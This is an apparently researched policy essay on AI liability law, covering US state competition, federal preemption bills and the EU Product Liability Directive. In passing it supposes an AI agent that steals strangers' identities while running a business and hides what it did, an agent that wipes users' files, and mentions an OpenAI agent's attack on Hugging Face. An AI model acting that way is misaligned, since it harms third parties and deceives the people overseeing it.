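Suppose a developer has its head office in a state with 3 per cent of its American users. Its chatbot injures 1,000 people a year, spread evenly across its American users, and the average claim costs $2 million, so claims cost the developer $2 billion a year. If the state abolishes liability for AI systems, the 30 people injured there each year lose $60 million in compensation. The developer saves that amount, which is 3 per cent of its yearly cost, but still has to pay the other 970 victims.

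A lenient state AI law saves a company money on its users in that state even if the company is based elsewhere, so it gives companies no reason to move there. A change in Delaware's company law, by contrast, covers every shareholder of a Delaware company, wherever they live. EU data protection law works more like Delaware's, because a company that settles in Dublin gets the Irish regulator for its users across the EU.

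The main gap in this reasoning is that it leaves out contracts. A developer can name a lenient state's law and courts in its terms of service, as xAI has done with Texas. If 600 of the 1,000 victims had accepted such terms, and judges enforced them against injury claims, the developer's saving would rise from 3 per cent to about 61 per cent. The real saving would probably be much lower, because judges often refuse to let a contract override an important policy of the user's own state. The other 400 victims, such as people whom a user attacked with a chatbot's help, have not agreed to any terms. A state that wanted to attract developers by weakening liability would therefore do better to make its courts enforce these contracts than to cut damages for its own residents.

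The opposite worry is that states will be too strict. Suppose a state with 3 per cent of users and no developers doubles what its victims receive, giving its 30 victims an extra $60 million in total. If the developer recovers that money through one national subscription price, the state's residents pay only about $1.8 million of it. Richard Neely, a judge on West Virginia's highest court, wrote openly in the 1980s that he would keep moving money from out-of-state companies to injured West Virginians as long as the system allowed it.

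There is some evidence that other judges were also biased against out-of-state businesses. Alexander Tabarrok and Eric Helland found in 1999 that awards against these businesses were about $363,000 higher in states that choose judges in partisan elections than in states with non-partisan ones. They attributed about $230,000 of the difference to this bias.

Congress has limited suits under state law before, in the case of light aircraft. Cessna stopped making small piston planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of injury suits, although a recession and a large stock of used planes had also hurt sales. Kansas, where the company is based, has about 1 per cent of the US population and could do little about suits over crashes in other states. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna soon built a new factory in Kansas.

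### Whether tort reform moves anyone

Most of the evidence on whether people move for lighter liability concerns doctors. Daniel Kessler, William Sage and David Becker found in 2005 that states adopting limits on liability, such as caps on damages, had about 3.3 per cent more doctors three years later than they would otherwise have had. David Matsa found in 2007 that caps made no difference to the supply of doctors for the average resident, but increased the number of specialists in the most remote areas by 10 to 12 per cent. Texas capped damages in 2003 and its politicians credited the cap with bringing in doctors, but a 2015 study by David Hyman, Charles Silver and colleagues found no such effect.

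Liability seems to affect where some doctors practice, mostly at the margin, but it is likely to affect where AI developers locate even less. A doctor can escape a state's malpractice law by moving her practice, because she treats patients where she works. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin still faces claims from its users in California.

Studies of whole economies are harder to interpret. Thomas Campbell, Daniel Kessler and George Shepherd found that productivity and employment grew faster in most industries in states that had reduced liability. But states that pass business-friendly liability laws often pass other business-friendly laws at the same time.

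### The threats to leave California

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against mass casualties and similar disasters, and would have let the attorney general sue them. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt a company. Elon Musk, who had just announced that he was moving X and SpaceX to Texas over an unrelated law, supported the bill.

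Wiener was right about the law, because a developer could escape the bill only by giving up its customers in California, which has about 12 per cent of Americans. The threat to leave could still matter politically, because the state would lose the income tax of engineers who moved, whether or not the move helped the company in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but his main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models.

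A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives injured people no new claim. No developer is known to have left California because of it. Anthropic had endorsed the bill and published its framework before the law took effect in January 2026. A month after the signing, California's attorney general announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state as part of a deal over its corporate restructuring. This is good evidence that a light law doesn't drive developers away, but weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have cost them more.

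New York weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it, after companies had argued for one common standard. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described a bill with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, with penalties of $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

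Illinois then went further than California. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to write risk frameworks and pay for yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). It follows the California and New York laws (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026) and passed with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The added audit requirement suggests that these three states are not racing to the bottom.

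Safety rules like these reach further than liability law. A developer can't audit a model for Illinois alone, so an audit required there in effect covers users everywhere. That is probably why companies have fought harder over state regulation than over state tort law.

### Shields from liability

Illinois also considered protecting developers. Senate Bill 3444 would have freed them from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, as long as they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) lists the other conditions:

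- The harm came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human control.
- The model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or more than $100 million worth of computing.
- The developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, from which it could remove trade secrets.

A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making an agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

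OpenAI supported the bill. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes Wired's view that this was a shift for the company, which had mostly opposed bills that increased liability. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe distress.

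The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on fault, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low standard. Nuclear operators, for instance, pay through insurance pools regardless of intent, and those pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

Illinois has fewer than 4 per cent of Americans, so by the arithmetic above the shield would have given OpenAI little protection unless a disaster struck there. A better explanation for the company's support is the one it gave Munis, that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. A weak state law may be more useful as a draft for Congress than as protection in that state.

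The bill was never likely to pass. Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to survive, and an advocacy group said that 90 per cent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The last entry in the legislature's record of the bill is a committee deadline of 24 April, and in May lawmakers passed the audit law instead.

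California's SB 813, which would have shielded developers who met outside standards, did not pass in 2025. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised risk framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence does not affect an injured Texan's negligence claim.

Other states have expanded liability, mostly in small ways. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own, and has let people sue over companion chatbots that break certain safety rules. Utah had already stopped companies from using AI as a defence to consumer protection claims. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would make developers liable in some cases even if they had been careful, had not become law by April 2026. No state appears to have adopted general strict liability for AI developers, although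 each would gain from doing so at the expense of companies elsewhere.

### Frazier and Weil

The best-known exchange on whether states should make these rules took place in June 2025. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued in AI Frontiers for leaving the matter to Congress. He said that developers sell one product nationwide and that each new state law requires them to hire more lawyers, which large companies can afford and small ones often can't. In his view, terms such as "unreasonable risk" have no settled meaning in AI, and state judges and officials lack the expertise to define them. He also feared "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer products.

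The law professor Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that this argument confuses regulation with liability. States can set different rules about testing, and a company has to comply with all of them. Strict liability sets no such rules to comply with. It also doesn't require lawmakers to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is.

Weil prefers strict liability because he thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects judges to ask whether an AI developer followed normal safety practice, but never whether it should have built the model at all.

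He helped design the Rhode Island bill, and gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable business. The agent steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done. The user could not have known. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would instead have to prove that a person who behaved like the agent would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could have foreseen it.

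Weil has the better argument about compliance costs, and his example shows a real gap in the law. But only about 0.3 per cent of Americans live in Rhode Island, so its law would compensate Rhode Islanders without giving a developer much reason to redesign a national product. Creating the incentive Weil wants would take action by many states or by Congress. He accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules, and he objected to the moratorium Frazier favoured mainly because it offered nothing in place of state law.

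Other scholars would rather develop existing law. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, thinks special rules for AI discourage useful products and favour big companies, and that a rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether a manager or an algorithm was biased. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as more flexible than strict liability, partly because it accounts for the benefits a developer creates for others. He would let a case reach a jury, without further proof of carelessness, when a model does something closely analogous to a crime.

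Ramakrishnan also argues that relying on lawsuits alone discourages research that everyone else depends on, because a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence against itself. He concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed. If he is right, a federal law that blocked state safety rules and left only injury suits would remove requirements to disclose dangers, while the threat of liability would still discourage disclosure.

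*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) describes countries as choosing between regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between laws, and fragmentation. American states face a similar choice. Applying the law of the victim's home state leaves little room for arbitrage, but a developer then faces fifty versions of tort law. Each company would have only one law to follow if courts applied the law of the developer's home state, but states with large AI industries would then have a reason to weaken their laws.

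### What Congress and the president have tried to override

Frazier's complaint about the number of state AI bills now has more support. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Most concern subjects such as deepfakes or biased decisions and have little to do with injury claims.

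Whether a federal law would also block injury suits depends heavily on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst during surgery. Congress had barred states from adding "requirements" for approved medical devices, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict could count as one. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued after a boat propeller killed his wife. The federal statute displaced only a state "law or regulation", and the Court let him sue because those words did not naturally include judge-made tort law. The table applies this distinction to the main federal attempts to override state AI laws.

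| Federal move | Status on 5 December 2026 | State regulation of developers | Injury suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Removed by the Senate | Blocked, with exceptions | Ordinary negligence probably safe, AI-specific liability laws blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force | Open to federal lawsuits and loss of funds | Unaffected unless the government challenges a liability law |
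| House draft, June 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Laws aimed at model development blocked for three years | Ordinary negligence probably safe, liability laws aimed at developers in doubt |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | In committee, with changes proposed | Blocked in three areas | Mostly safe, but auditors gain immunity |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | No published text | Overridden | Unknown |
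| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Under revision | Frontier safety laws blocked | Damages apparently safe, orders suspending a model restricted |

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" that regulated AI, except general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. The quoted phrase resembles the boat statute's wording, so families suing over a chatbot could probably have continued, but Rhode Island's bill would have been unenforceable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

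In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws this way. EPIC is right that the order does not invalidate any law by itself, since a judge would have to strike down each one.

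The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to take care that automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans did not discriminate. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many testing requirements. Colorado weakened its standard, but the federal government's lawsuit explains the change at least as well as competition from other states does. Polis also had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

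The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from regulating AI development. The first detailed House response came in June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It covered laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A general negligence rule does not target AI, but a strict liability statute written for AI developers might.

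Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the idea in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would bar new state obligations on developers only for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors. That text appears to allow injury suits, though a developer might argue that a verdict based on its failure to publish a risk created a new transparency obligation. The bill would make licensed auditors immune from most suits over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, according to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*.

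On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. That would remove most of the conflict with Illinois, but also most of the uniformity that Frazier wanted.

Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care for the most advanced developers and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also override state AI laws. The duty of care would matter a great deal to victims if they could sue over a breach, but the reported terms do not make clear whether they could.

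Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override the California, New York and Illinois safety laws but leave child safety laws alone, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). More unusually, it would stop state legislatures and judges from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To block a model, the US Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Florida's request to restrict OpenAI's new models could conflict with that rule, though its claims for money probably would not. After criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

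Congress could also raise liability across the country. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. A federal claim of that kind would give a developer the same exposure for a victim in Providence as for one in San Francisco, which no single state can do.

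## The European Union's Product Liability Directive: one standard, many courts

The EU already has something close to the federal claim that some House Democrats want. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless, and software counts as a product. Member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

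Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but if an update substantially changes a chatbot launched in 2022, the law treats it as a new product from the date of the update.

### What a victim can claim

The directive covers AI systems whether they run on a phone or in the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. It also covers free chatbots if the company supplies them commercially, for example in exchange for personal data. It excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

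The hard question for chatbots is whether the advice they give counts as part of the product. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and gives media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, where the writer had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will argue that the same applies to a chatbot's advice about taking two medicines together. The user will answer that the software composed the advice itself, and that the directive covers damage software causes "through its execution". The user's argument is probably stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

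The directive compensates people, not companies, for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including psychological harm that a doctor has certified;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work.

The directive does not cover lost money, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not help those customers.

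The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once she makes a plausible case, the judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The judge must presume a defect if the company does not comply, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

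A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This development risk defence looks weak for false medical answers, because every developer knows that chatbots give them. It would be stronger for a kind of behaviour that nobody had seen before. Developers cannot use their terms of service to exclude or limit liability to victims, as American law sometimes allows.

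### Someone to sue in Europe

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets the victim sue the importer that put the product on the EU market, or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. If there is neither, the victim can sue the warehouse and delivery company that handled the product. A distributor is liable only if no one higher in the supply chain can be identified and it fails to name its supplier within a month. Some online marketplaces are liable on the same terms. Anyone who puts their own name on the product counts as its manufacturer.

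This helps the woman in Lisbon, whose developer had no European office. Software needs no warehouse, but the developer must have an EU representative under the AI Act, and the directive probably makes that representative liable for her injury. She could then sue the representative in Lisbon as the place where the damage occurred, without arguing that her injury claim is a contract claim. She would have difficulty collecting the money if the representative were a small consultancy without insurance.

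### What the states must share and what they can vary

Member states may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless it allows them to. National law determines how compensation is calculated, including whether and how much to pay for pain and suffering, and whether relatives can claim. It also governs the ordinary standard of proof, disclosure before trial and from third parties, and the penalties for withholding evidence.

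States can also drop the development risk defence for some products, or keep older laws that exclude it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have also proposed looser wording for the "excessive difficulties" test. The directive does not clearly allow this change, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is permitted.

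At least four countries have passed laws implementing the directive. Hungary was first, in December 2025, and Croatia and Lithuania followed in the summer of 2026. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament voted for its law on 8 October, and Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. The Dutch bill was before the lower house in September. In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

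Late transposition matters to victims because they cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. If Portugal misses the deadline, the woman in Lisbon would have to sue under its 1989 law, which does not mention software. Portuguese judges would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for her loss.

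### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive for claims that do depend on fault, such as one by a job applicant whom an algorithm rejected because of her ethnicity. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let judges presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

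Members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as innovative. She wants a law that also covers testing. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

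Kokalari's argument is weaker for victims than for regulators, because the AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages. Van Sparrentak is right about testing, since the product directive would not have helped Hugging Face after the OpenAI agent's attack. The victim was a company, and the agent was arguably not yet on the market. But the withdrawn proposal would have made existing national claims easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation, so reviving it would not give victims everything its supporters want.

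### Where to sue, and whose law applies

The directive does not change the Brussels I or Rome II regulations. Under Brussels I, a victim can sue where the company is based, where she was hurt, or where the event that caused the harm happened, which in a product case is the place of manufacture. In 2014 the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian who had bought a German-made bicycle in Austria and fallen in Germany when its fork came loose. He sued in Salzburg, but the Court placed the causing event in Germany, where the company had made the bicycle. For a chatbot made in California, the place of manufacture gives the victim no additional European court.

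Under Article 5 of Rome II, the law of the victim's home country normally governs product claims. But if a company could not reasonably have foreseen that its product would be marketed there, the law of the company's own home country applies instead. A developer that blocks users in Malta, for instance, might escape Maltese law if someone there used a virtual private network to get around the block.

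Seven EU countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, apply a 1973 Hague convention to product claims instead of Rome II. The two usually, but not always, lead to the same result. Suppose a visitor from Lisbon subscribes to a chatbot in Amsterdam and falls ill there. An Irish judge would apply Portuguese law under Rome II if the company also marketed the chatbot in Portugal. A Dutch judge who thought the convention covered software would apply Dutch law, because the visitor acquired the product and fell ill in the Netherlands.

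### Collective actions in three countries

The law of the victim's home country also determines how much she receives, so a Portuguese user who sues in Dublin should get the amount for pain and suffering that Portuguese law provides. The advantages of choosing a court are mostly procedural, and the biggest difference between courts is in collective actions. A 2020 directive requires every member state to let approved bodies sue for groups of consumers, but it leaves much of the design to each country.

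| | Netherlands | Germany | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Non-profit foundations and associations that meet governance rules | Approved consumer associations | Associations and individual citizens |
| Whom the case covers | Residents who do not opt out, and normally people abroad who opt in | People who register, until three weeks after the hearing ends | Residents who do not opt out |
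| Outside funding | Allowed, but judges check the funder's influence | Allowed, if the funder takes no more than 10 per cent | Allowed, but claimants must disclose the agreement |
| Costs | The loser pays, usually at modest fixed rates | The loser pays, on a capped claim value | Claimants normally pay no court fees |

Suppose an AI agent wipes the private files of 100,000 people in each country, and each victim spends €150 to recover them. Hardly anyone would sue alone. An opt-out case covering all the victims in one country would be worth €15 million, and a Dutch funder promised 20 per cent could make €3 million. If 5 per cent of the German victims registered, their case would be worth €750,000, and the funder could take at most 10 per cent, or €75,000, probably less than the case would cost to run. Actual payments in the opt-out countries would be less than €15 million, because many people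 never collect small sums.

Personal injuries fit these procedures badly, because each victim has a different medical history. In 2023 an Amsterdam court refused to let foundations claim collectively against TikTok for non-material harm, partly for this reason. BVMed (2026), the trade association of German medical device makers, nevertheless fears a significant rise in mass claims, partly because of outside funding.

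### One chatbot, five countries

Imagine that a San Francisco company supplies its chatbot to Europeans through a Dublin subsidiary. After an update in 2027, it tells users in Finland, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Portugal that two medicines are safe together, and one person in each country suffers liver damage. These are the main courts open to them:

| Court | Who can sue there | What it changes |
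|---|---|---|
| The victim's home court | That victim | Local lawyers and the victim's own language, with limited disclosure in most countries |
| Dublin | All five | Broad disclosure of documents, but no commercial funding and a risk of paying the winner's costs |
| San Francisco | All five, unless the judge sends them back to Europe | A jury, broad disclosure, lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, and possibly American damages |
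| The home court of a European company that sells the chatbot under its own name | That company's customers, and perhaps the others | A chance to bring the subsidiary into the same case |

The Dublin judge would have to apply five national laws to one defect. The laws would mostly treat the defect the same way, but the Finnish user would not face the development risk defence, and the awards for pain and suffering would differ. The Portuguese user's claim would be weaker than the others if Portugal had still not transposed the directive.

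A Dutch foundation could not simply add the other four victims to a case in Amsterdam. Each was hurt in their home country, and the place of damage gives a Dutch court jurisdiction only over damage in the Netherlands. To include them, the foundation would need a defendant based in the Netherlands, such as a health insurer that offered the chatbot to its customers under its own brand. Brussels I would then allow the foundation to add the Dublin company if the claims were closely connected, but Dutch law also requires a sufficient link between a collective case and the Netherlands.

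For a serious injury, the victim's home court is probably the best choice in Europe, unless the case depends on internal documents, as many AI cases will. Then a court in Dublin or San Francisco looks more attractive, although an American judge could dismiss foreign victims' claims, as the judges did in the Scottish air crash case.

### What happened under the 1985 directive

The 1985 directive was also meant to be a common standard, and it did prevent a race to the bottom in substantive law. States could choose a few options, such as a cap on total damages for identical defects, which Germany set at €85 million. But lenient options gave companies little reason to move, because the law of the victim's home usually applied. Luxembourg, which competes hard for companies through its tax rules, still refused them the development risk defence. The Court of Justice also stopped states from going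 further than the directive, ruling against France and Greece in 2002. The new directive abolishes the caps on damages.

But the common rules produced few cases. A 2018 Commission evaluation found only about 800 claims across the EU between 2000 and 2016, though the Commission thought there had been more because companies settle many claims privately. According to the preamble to the new directive, restrictions on claims and the difficulty of obtaining evidence kept the number low. Covington (2025) expects it to rise, mainly because the new directive covers more products and more kinds of damage.

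The lawsuits over PIP breast implants show how much the choice of court can still matter. PIP, a French company, had filled implants with industrial silicone and went bankrupt in 2010, so women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified its quality system. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to make interim payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, most of whom lived outside France. Five months later Germany's highest civil court rejected a German woman's claim. These were negligence claims, which the directive did not govern, so they show how outcomes can differ outside its common standard.

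Under the new directive, competition is likely to shift to procedure. Wolf Theiss expects procedural requirements to differ between countries in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). There is little sign so far that states are weakening their procedures to attract companies, and some have tried to avoid attracting claims. For example, when the Netherlands allowed collective claims for damages in 2020, it also required a Dutch link, partly to keep out foreign disputes.

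Ireland deserves particular attention because many American companies have subsidiaries there. Its Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 that a centuries-old rule bars outsiders from financing someone else's lawsuit for profit. If a developer's only European company is in Dublin, the Irish courts are the only ones in the EU that can hear every European victim's claim, and they are also among the hardest in which to fund a large case.
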